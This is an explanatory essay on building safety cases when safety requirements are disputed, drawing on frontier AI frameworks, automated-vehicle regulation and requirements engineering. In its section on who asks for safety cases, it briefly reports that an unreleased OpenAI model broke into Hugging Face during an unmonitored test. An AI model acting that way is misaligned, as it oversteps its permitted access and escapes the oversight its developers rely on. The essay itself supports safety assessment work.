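# Building safety cases for AI systems when the safety requirements are disputed

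## What a safety case is and where AI developers use one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Usually the organisation that builds or operates the system writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or board of directors relies on it to decide whether the system may go into service. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft have worked this way for decades. Since about 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have been adopting the method. "Assurance case" is the broader term for the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or fairness.

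*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Safety engineers more often use the terms "claims" for objectives and "context" for scope. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the doors do not close on a passenger". Evidence is any record that bears on the claim, such as test results, calculations, inspection reports or data from operation. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence is enough for the claim. Context is the set of conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold, since a vehicle that is safe at walking pace in a car park may be unsafe on a main road. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

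### An invented shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a city centre. The shuttle would carry passengers and share the street with pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary traffic. The city authority has to decide whether to let it run.

The company could give the authority a checklist showing that someone inspected the brakes, calibrated the sensors and trained the maintenance staff, or a test report showing that the shuttle stopped in every trial on a closed track. Both are useful, but neither is a safety case, because the authority would still have to work out for itself whether the shuttle will be safe enough among schoolchildren on a wet afternoon. A safety case has to argue from the evidence to that conclusion. Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases by their focus on outcomes. The main claim of a safety case is that the system is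 safe enough, whereas adherence to a design standard is a fact about a product and testing with the best available techniques is a fact about a process.

AI developers also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its abilities, test results and safeguards. A system card can contain much of the evidence a safety case would need but lack the argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for separate "Risk Reports" every three to six months. These overlap a good deal with system cards, but Anthropic adds structure to reach an overall assessment of risk, and the reports must explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

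### Drawing the argument as a tree

Long arguments are hard to check in prose, so engineers draw them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most common of the diagram languages for this. In GSN a claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how the goals below it are meant to support the goal above. Context boxes hang off to the side and pin down the terms. For the shuttle, a very small tree might look like this:

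```
Goal 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers
        on its city route
  Context: route map, operating hours, weather limits,
           definition of "acceptably safe"
  Strategy: argue over each hazard in the hazard log

    Goal 2: The risk of striking a pedestrian or cyclist
            is acceptably low
      Solution: report on track tests with moving dummies

    Goal 3: The risk of injury to passengers from hard braking
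            is acceptably low
      Solution: braking data from trial runs

    Goal 4: The risk of the doors trapping someone
            is acceptably low
      Solution: test report on the door sensors
```

Goal 1 is the top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to establish. Goals 2 to 4 are sub-claims, and breaking Goal 1 into them is called decomposition. A real case would have many more layers, and each sub-claim would probably need several pieces of evidence.

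Hawkins works through a tree of the same shape for an infusion pump that delivers insulin. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the strategy is to address each hazard in the pump's hazard log. The three goals underneath concern low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The argument depends heavily on context boxes that define the top goal's terms. One ties "routine use" to the user's guide and the treatment guidelines. Another ties "adequately safe" to a guidance document that requires the risk from every hazard to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

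The other well-known notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), would keep the shuttle's four claims and three pieces of evidence but link them differently. Where GSN has a strategy, CAE has an argument node containing the reason the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one. For the shuttle, that reason depends on collisions, hard braking and doors being the only hazards that matter. A statement that a decomposition is adequate, like this one, is called a side-claim. This side-claim is false, because a battery fire could injure everyone aboard even if all three sub-claims were true.

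A safety case also needs an argument connecting its lowest claims to their evidence, which writers sometimes leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this fault in a CAE template for frontier AI from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The template places evidence directly below the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining why any test results should establish a claim that strong.

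Both notations descend from the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the parts of an everyday argument in the 1950s. *Data* are the facts the arguer starts from, such as that the shuttle stopped for every dummy on the track. The *claim* is the conclusion, here that the shuttle will stop for people on the route. A *warrant* justifies the step from data to claim, in this case that dummies on a track resemble people in a street closely enough. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the conclusion would be false, such as low winter sun blinding the cameras. Toulmin's scheme also has *backing*, which supports the warrant, and *qualifiers* such as "almost certainly". Qualifiers matter because, as Hawkins points out, safety arguments are mostly inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion more or less probable but cannot prove it. The safety literature now uses a broader term,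 "defeater", for any stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

### What the shuttle must do, and what can go wrong

The claims in the tree are based on statements about what people want from the shuttle. They use words like "hazard" and "risk", which have narrower meanings in safety work than in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A condition that someone wants to hold in the world where the system operates | The shuttle does not strike people who are crossing the street |
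| Specification | A description of what the system itself must do, in terms it can sense and control | When the sensors register an object in the shuttle's path, the controller applies the brakes |
| Domain assumption | A statement about the world, true whatever the system does, that links specification to requirement | People who step into the street are not hidden from the sensors until the last moment |
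| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A heavy vehicle moving close to people on foot |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity | The chance, over a year of service, that the shuttle hits someone, weighed by how badly it would hurt them |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all safety measures | The chance of a collision that is left once the shuttle has its sensors, brakes and speed limit |
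| Acceptance criterion | The level or kind of residual risk that counts as acceptable | Passengers and pedestrians come to harm no more often than with the city's ordinary buses |

The requirement and the specification are easy to confuse. The company can test the specification in a workshop by putting objects in front of the sensors and watching the brakes, but the requirement is about what happens on a street with other people in it. If a row of parked vans hides a child until the last moment, the shuttle can fully meet its specification and still hit the child, because the domain assumption was false.

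### From nuclear licensing to AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce the safety case, in 1965. A reactor at Windscale had caught fire eight years earlier. Hawkins traces the spread of safety cases to that accident and two later ones, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator.

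Before this, assurance in such industries mostly meant obeying design rules. A rule might specify the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall, and an inspector would measure it. The accidents of the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on this approach. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected that it did not encourage companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. A company that had met every rule had little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. Under the alternative, goal-setting regulation, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses means that suit its plant and must argue that it has met the goal. This approach seems attractive for AI because detailed design rules for frontier models would probably be out of date within months.

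The defence sector also adopted safety cases, and the best-known example of a bad one was for a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He also concluded that a competently prepared case would have saved the aircraft. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued more generally that the method encourages confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Hawkins accepts much of the criticism but blames practice rather than the idea, in particular the habit of writing the case after the design is finished. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence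 either way.

### Who asks for one at the end of 2026

Of the frontier developers, Google DeepMind has the most explicit requirement for safety cases, set out in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, published in April, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards, for example by helping with major cyberattacks. When a model reaches such a level, the company develops safeguards, assesses the residual risk and supplements that assessment with a safety case. An internal governance body must then find the residual risk acceptable before the company deploys the model externally. For models that could speed up AI research, the same review covers high-risk uses inside the company. The lower "tracked" levels require a residual risk assessment but no safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case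 as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic asks for something very similar in different terms. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, lists capability thresholds and for each one recommends that developers "make a strong argument" for a stated conclusion, such as that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy relies on such arguments instead of fixed safety levels because Anthropic does not think it can specify the right tests and safeguards far in advance. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

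OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, provides for a documented justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI is revising its older Preparedness Framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought this older framework fitted the systems it was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, the company published early guidelines for safety cases in training, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star".

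The September guidelines are relevant to a complaint Feakins and colleagues made in the spring, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly come at the end of development and amount to saying that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, trust an engine because of decisions made throughout its design, and the tests before release are one step among many. OpenAI's proposal to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues would at least move the safety argument to a point when developers can still change the model.

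Safety cases were used in other fields before frontier AI developers took them up. Buhl and colleagues use a definition that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2007, and they list defence software and autonomous vehicles among the fields that already use safety cases. For vehicles, the standards body UL published UL 4600 in 2020, which calls for the maker of an autonomous product to provide a safety case. In health care, England's National Health Service was asking suppliers of clinical software for a "clinical safety case" well before frontier developers took an interest.

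### The box marked "acceptably safe"

Under all of these arrangements, someone has to show that a system meets a standard. The insulin pump case can do that because its context box for "adequately safe" refers to an outside guidance document. The shuttle's box also needs a definition, and the company would like it to read "harms people no more often than the buses it replaces". Parents at a school on the route might want it to say that the shuttle stays off their street when children are leaving. The two sides can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Goal 1 is true.

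Frontier AI developers do not share a single standard for acceptable risk. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million, but nobody is bound by that threshold. OpenAI counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, but does not specify how improbable such an incident must be. Google DeepMind considers, among other things, whether rival models are equally capable and less well guarded, so the same model could become more acceptable after a competitor releases an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. It would prefer outside bodies to judge which arguments are adequate, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer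 make the final determination on its own Risk Reports.

Part of the answer may be for the safety case to defend the standard itself. Buhl and colleagues want developers to justify their capability thresholds as well as show that their models stay below them. But that justification depends on a further view about how much risk is tolerable and who may impose it on whom, and people can reject that view too. A requirement is disputed when the affected parties disagree about its meaning, threshold, scope or authority. The shuttle company cannot settle whose definition to use by running more track tests.

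## Wording the main claim and finding what is disputed in it

The top-level claim of a safety case determines which hazards, sub-claims and evidence the case has to include. Suppose the company behind the invented shuttle claims that its vehicle "injures people no more often than an average driver does". Its hazard log then needs to list only events that could injure someone, and its evidence has to include injury figures for human drivers. If the city adds "and does not obstruct the emergency services", the engineers need a new log entry for a shuttle that stops in front of a fire engine, a new sub-claim that this rarely happens, and tests with sirens and flashing lights. Stopping whenever the sensors are unsure was a safety measure under the original wording, but the engineers now also have to treat it as a possible cause of harm.

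A reviewer who works through the lower levels of a safety case will not easily notice what the top-level claim leaves out. Every sub-claim about injuries could be true and well supported even if the shuttle delays a fire engine. The wording of the top-level claim therefore deserves attention first. It involves at least five choices: whether any risk may remain, which harms count, whose harm counts, what to compare the system with, and what period to cover. Automated vehicles are a useful example because regulators in several countries have recently had to write these choices down.

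### Whether any risk may remain

People can agree that a vehicle must be safe and still mean different things by "safe". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares UN, EU, German and British rules on automated driving. It describes "safety" and "risk" in everyday language as "empty signifiers", words without a fixed content that each speaker fills in differently. Some people mean absolute safety, the absence of any risk, which is also how dictionaries tend to define the word. Engineers usually mean relative safety, where a system is safe if the remaining risk is low enough to tolerate.

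An absolute safety claim about a vehicle in ordinary traffic is almost certainly false. Developers cannot foresee every situation on an open street, and a vehicle cautious enough to avoid all risk would hardly move. Nolte and colleagues found absolute wording in the German regulation on permits for driverless vehicles. One paragraph prohibits the vehicles from endangering life and limb, and another requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out such hazards. Taken literally, these rules would ban the vehicles. However, a further paragraph allows the ordinary risk of local traffic, and an annex calls for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. A company could therefore use the same regulation to justify a top-level claim that its vehicle poses no danger, no more danger than ordinary local traffic, or less danger than human drivers.

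Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer. Under the act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", so some risk may remain and somebody has to decide how much.

The early 2026 draft of the UN's global rules mixed the two senses. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes the main test as relative, since the manufacturer has to show that any remaining risk is below an "unreasonable" level. But the draft also said that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that no driving system could meet this requirement, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the distance vehicles need to stop. The objection is right if a vehicle "causes" every collision that it fails to prevent.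 The requirement is much less strict if the word covers only collisions that are the vehicle's fault, and whether a system meets it then depends heavily on how investigators assign fault.

### Which harms count, and whose

A relative claim has to specify which outcomes count as risks. Nolte and colleagues reviewed versions of UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier set of rules on automated lane keeping, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles. They found that both define "unreasonable" risk as risk that is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but neither defines "risk". A manufacturer working from the UN text could compare accidents, traffic violations or even changes in traffic flow. The EU text implies that the risk is of injury and death, but doesn't state this.

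The usual engineering definition of harm, from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Nolte and colleagues prefer to define harm as the violation of something that stakeholders value, which lets designers weigh competing values against each other. Their main example is physical wellbeing against mobility. A shuttle that drives very slowly and stops for every bird would injure hardly anyone, but it would be of little use to a passenger with a hospital appointment. The safety case would leave out the missed appointment under the engineering definition but include it under the wider one, and the company should then document how it balanced the two values. Nolte and colleagues see the British act as a possible model because it links acceptable safety to traffic offences and public inconvenience as well as to injuries.

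The engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen had already argued for a wider definition in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). According to Nolte and colleagues, they reviewed the main automotive safety standards and gave examples of safety problems that the standards' technical definitions do not cover. They object mainly to judging safety by "net harm", the total of injuries and costs after gains are offset against losses. The shuttle could halve the number of injuries on its route, for example, but most of the people it injured might be wheelchair users whom its cameras had failed to recognise. Net harm would have fallen, but many people would still refuse to call the shuttle safe. Koopman and Widen therefore define risk partly by how important a loss is to stakeholders, and they count "negative societal externalities" and the injury or death of animals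 as losses.

Nolte and colleagues share the aim but dislike the terminology. They point out that older definitions of risk already allow for such concerns, and they think the new term "loss" mostly moves the difficulty from one word to another. This disagreement probably matters little to someone writing a safety case, who has to list the outcomes that count either way. A longer list makes the case harder to argue because there is no agreed measure of outcomes such as public inconvenience. That may justify keeping the list short, but it doesn't justify leaving the list implicit.

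People may also dispute whose harm counts. The rules that Nolte and colleagues reviewed mostly protect vehicle occupants and other road users. In May 2026, when experts were finishing the new UN rules, an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The session report, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, records that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts questioned whether vehicles should have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter until July. The proposal could change a safety case considerably. If a deer is only an obstacle, hitting it matters because the passengers may be injured. If the deer is a road user, the manufacturer also has to show that the vehicle poses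 no unreasonable risk to the deer.

### Which driver to compare with

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They contain two tests. As *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) summarises them, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it must not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

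The rules consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which fall under separate treaties. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

Neither test sets a numerical threshold. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and left the manufacturer to justify its system in a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance, under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, check for the behaviours of good drivers, or do both, and the text does not presume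 that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore both honestly claim to match a competent and careful driver while holding their vehicles to different standards.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objected to this standard, because it has no defined baseline and no stated way to show equivalence. It wanted measurable criteria for specific driving scenarios. It preferred a standard of "unreasonable risk" to the ban on causing collisions, but that term is at least as open to interpretation. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in ISO 26262, a leading safety standard for vehicle electronics, which relies on "valid societal moral concepts" that an engineer cannot look up. In spring 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed a clarification for the UN guidance. Judging by the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and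 interpretation* (2026), the proposal is circular, because a performance problem would be an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk".

Britain's 2024 act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety to be better with them than without them. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) includes a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the act permits. This is still a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

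The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average driver. Every respondent wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When the previous government later proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Several wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

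Some people suggested a numerical target, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined to set one because too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to give statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their collision data. Crash figures also arrive only after the department has decided whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and responding safely to emergency services.

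The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. In a safety case, this would be a side-claim that needs its own evidence. The consultation acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks from human drivers. A vehicle could signal correctly and keep its distance but still fail to recognise a child in a Halloween costume.

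The choice of data can also make the comparison easier or harder. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants acceptance criteria stricter than the current accident record, based on recent figures for the same area and kind of service. It warns that using decades-old national averages could let safety deteriorate. The British safety charity RoSPA worries that aggregate comparisons hide differences between drivers in experience, impairment and conditions. The draft's tenth principle partly meets both concerns by calling for data from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 September and the finished statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

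### Over what period

A safety claim can hold per kilometre but fail per year. A fleet that has 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres and drives two million kilometres a year will have about one injury crash a year. If the fleet grows tenfold and its crash rate stays the same, it will have about ten, and the people who live along the route will see ten times as many crashes. Whether the city is better off depends on what the new journeys replaced, which is presumably why the British act also compares road safety with what it would otherwise have been.

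The period also affects how early harms weigh against later benefits. The Department for Transport argues that a stricter standard would delay deployment and the expected improvement in road safety. That argument works only if benefits in later years count towards the claim. People injured in the first year may not be among those who benefit later.

### What counts as a catastrophe

People writing safety cases for frontier AI face the same choices but have less to compare against, since a general-purpose model has no careful and competent human equivalent. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) replaces the comparison with a probability. Its top-level claim is that the AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period the approval covers. Its example of a catastrophe is billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and its example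 of an acceptable probability is 0.1%. The paper says a system "causes" a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, so a model that helped a terrorist build a weapon would usually count as a cause.

This wording settles most of the five choices, at least for illustration, but it excludes many harms. Clymer and colleagues note that people could write safety cases about harmful bias, but they leave such harms outside their own definition, so a hiring model that wrongly rejected a million applicants could pass.

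Buhl and colleagues' definition of catastrophe includes "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order", but their sample objective, described in the first section, counts only events with at least 1,000 deaths. A model that helped overturn an election without killing anyone could be catastrophic by their definition and still meet the sample objective. A real safety case could easily narrow its main claim in the same way, because deaths are easier to count than political damage.

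The probabilities also differ widely. For a deployment window of one year, Clymer and colleagues' example of 0.1% is ten thousand times the one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for disasters of roughly similar size. Neither group argues that the public would accept its figure.

For British vehicles, Parliament wrote the comparison into law, and a minister sets the standard after a public consultation and decides which vehicles meet it. Clymer and colleagues would let either a regulator or an industry committee assess a developer's case. That choice matters a lot when the threshold is unsettled. Under the company frameworks described earlier, developers mostly choose their own thresholds and judge their own models against them.

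### Three readings of "safe" for the shuttle

The shuttle company first wanted to compare its vehicle with the buses it would replace. Suppose it now accepts a comparison with the average driver, who in this invented city has 1.0 injury crashes per million kilometres. The regulator insists on a comparison with a careful and competent driver, who has 0.5. A pedestrians' association wants at most 0.1 pedestrian injuries per million kilometres and does not mention passengers.

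These may look like three points on one scale, from lenient to strict. But the association is counting something different, so a shuttle can satisfy it and fail the regulator, or the reverse. Here are two possible results, both per million kilometres:

| Party | "Safe" means at most | 0.4 injury crashes, 0.2 pedestrian injuries | 0.8 injury crashes, 0.05 pedestrian injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.0 injury crashes | Safe | Safe |
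| Regulator | 0.5 injury crashes | Safe | Not safe |
| Pedestrians' association | 0.1 pedestrian injuries | Not safe | Safe |

The second result could come from a shuttle that brakes so hard for pedestrians that it throws its passengers around. An engineer told only to "make it safer" would not know whether to make the braking harder or softer.

### Would agreement on the facts end the dispute?

The most useful test is whether the parties would still disagree if they all accepted the same complete set of facts. The operator and the regulator have different thresholds, so they can accept every figure in the table and still give different answers. If both wanted at most 0.5 injury crashes and disagreed only about whether the shuttle achieves that, more driving would in principle settle the dispute.

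The British consultation cites research by Waymo, the US robotaxi company, on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. The research found 85% fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers, and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Someone who accepts these figures can still ask whether a careful and competent driver would have done better, or whether a 92% reduction is enough.

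"All the facts" has to include the consequences of each choice as well as the test results. The association might relax its limit if it learned that keeping it would stop the shuttle from running and that the passengers would drive instead. In that case, part of the apparent disagreement about values was about the limit's effect on traffic.

Some disputes remain even after this. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that certain words, such as "art" and "democracy", invite endless but reasonable disagreement. Such a word expresses approval of something with several parts, and people can rank the parts differently. Its users know that others contest their use, and new circumstances can change how they apply it. Gallie also required that rival users look back to a shared exemplar, such as a tradition they all admire. Without one, they might be using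 the same word for different things.

"Safe" fits most of this description. Calling the shuttle safe is a way of recommending it, and people can disagree about how to rank the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians. The careful and competent driver may even serve as the exemplar. People in the British government's workshops could easily describe how such a driver behaves, although they often found the phrase ambiguous.

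One objection to Gallie is that one answer may be better than the others even when people have long disagreed. They may go on disagreeing because they are misinformed or have something to gain. The workshops offer some support for this objection, because participants accepted the careful and competent standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. If the researchers had declared "safe" essentially contested at the outset, they might never have cleared up that misunderstanding. Gallie's account seems best kept for disagreement that remains after people have understood each other and looked at the same evidence.

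### Six kinds of dispute

To find out what remains, it helps to change one thing at a time and see whose answer changes.

| Dispute over | Test | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Replace the disputed word with each side's own description. Does the disagreement disappear? | Two officials argue about "careful driving" until they notice that one means few crashes and the other means smooth braking |
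| Scope of harm | Make one outcome worse and keep everything else the same. Do all sides think the system has become less safe? | The shuttle blocks more ambulances but injures no more people |
| Threshold | Agree on what to measure, then ask each side at what value its answer would change. Do the values differ? | The operator's answer changes at 1.0 injury crashes and the regulator's at 0.5 |
| Distribution | Keep the total harm the same and move some of it from one group to another. Does anyone's answer change? | Injuries shift from passengers to pedestrians |
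| Burden of proof | Give all sides the same threshold and the same incomplete evidence. Do they disagree about what should happen next? | After a short trial without injuries, the operator wants to start service and the regulator wants to wait |
| Authority | Keep the decision the same and change who makes it. Does anyone start or stop objecting? | Residents accept a speed limit from the city that they would not accept from the company |

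Many disputes are of more than one kind. If the shuttle injured more passengers but no more pedestrians, the association's answer would not change, so it disagrees with the regulator about the scope of harm. Its answer would change if injuries moved from passengers to pedestrians, so the dispute is also about distribution. And if both sides agreed to count pedestrian injuries, they might still want different limits. The draft British principles treat distribution separately from the overall standard, saying that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". But "disproportionate" is not defined by a number either, so a dispute about distribution can lead to one about the threshold.

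Disputes over the burden of proof need their own test because asking whether people would still disagree if they had complete facts gives a misleading answer. If everyone knew the shuttle's true injury rate, nobody would need to decide who must prove what, so the dispute would vanish and seem to have been purely factual. In practice the facts are always incomplete, and legal systems handle that differently. Sidley contrasts the EU, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The same evidence could leave a vehicle waiting for approval in one place and on sale in the other. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made a related complaint about the UN draft, that without a benchmark for "sufficient" validation a manufacturer might have to keep testing indefinitely.

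Authority is probably the easiest kind of dispute to miss, because people who object to the decision-maker often say they object to the standard. The company could offer the parents at the school a stricter injury limit for their street, or even agree to their request to keep the shuttle away when children are leaving. If the parents still objected because the company could lift the restriction without asking them, changing the injury limit in the claim would not help.

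## Turning goals into checkable requirements and finding where they conflict

The company, the regulator and the pedestrians' association each have aims for the shuttle, but nobody can test a braking controller against "injures few people". Engineers first have to turn each aim into conditions that a test or calculation can check. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that does this, also has methods for finding circumstances in which a system cannot meet two aims at once.

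### From the street to the controller

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field its basic condition in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997):

```
K, S ⊢ R
```

R is the requirement, S is the specification and K is the set of domain assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the assumptions in K are true and the machine satisfies S, the requirement holds. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

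Jackson (1997) writes in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. The programmer of the shuttle's brakes can therefore ignore parked vans, as long as someone else has considered them and included the result in the domain knowledge, K.

Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, so its specification is to release the brake when the motor speeds up. For this to satisfy the requirement, K must include the assumptions that the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press the accelerator exactly when they want to start. The reasoning is valid, but the first assumption is false, because the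 air conditioning can also speed up the motor on a hot day. The car would then release its handbrake while the driver was waiting to park, even though the software had met its specification.

The statements in K and S must also be consistent with each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an engineer with contradictory assumptions could "prove" that any vehicle is safe.

Van Lamsweerde separates several kinds of domain assumption. Some are laws of nature, such as that braking distance grows with the square of speed. Others are hypotheses that could stop being true, such as that pedestrians on the route are visible from nine metres away. Others are expectations about people, such as that maintenance staff replace worn tyres, and these may need training or written procedures to support them. People can negotiate, weaken or replace a requirement, but they can't do that with a description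 of the world, so if the pedestrians' association doubts the nine-metre figure, someone should measure the distance.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. Requirements engineers have since used the accident as their main example of a false K. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, uses Jackson's version, in which the requirement was that reverse thrust should be available whenever the aircraft was moving on the runway. The specification made it available whenever the wheels were turning. K included the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway, which is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning.

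The official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes different logic. The system allowed reverse thrust only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, so they came in about 20 knots faster than recommended, and they banked to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers did not work, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to spin up, began to work about four seconds after the left leg touched down.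 The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

The lesson about K still holds after the correction, but the false assumption was actually that an aircraft which has landed has its weight on both legs. The engineers had good reason to build in a lock, since reverse thrust in flight can cause a crash. They needed a signal for "on the ground" that would never be present in the air, and the one they chose came nine seconds late.

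The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators also said that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operations manual had affected what the crew did. The software's assumptions were therefore not solely to blame. But pilot behaviour belongs in K too, and an argument that the aircraft would stop in time had to include the assumption that crews land within the limits.

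### Breaking a goal into parts

Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues built a method, KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), on arguments of this kind. *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* describes how an analyst starts with a broad goal and asks how the system could achieve it, which produces sub-goals. The analyst can also ask why someone wants a detailed feature, to find the goal behind it. The analyst stops dividing a sub-goal once a single "agent" (a program, device or person) can take responsibility for it. KAOS uses the word "requirement" only for a sub-goal assigned to the software, which is close to what Zave and Jackson call a specification.

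For the invented shuttle, the goal might be that it stops before reaching anyone who steps into its path. A possible refinement has four parts:

- People who step into the path are visible from at least 9 metres away (the street).
- The brakes begin to act within 0.5 seconds of a person becoming visible (sensors and controller).
- The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 metres per second every second (brakes, tyres and road).
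- The shuttle never drives faster than it can stop within 9 metres under those conditions (controller).

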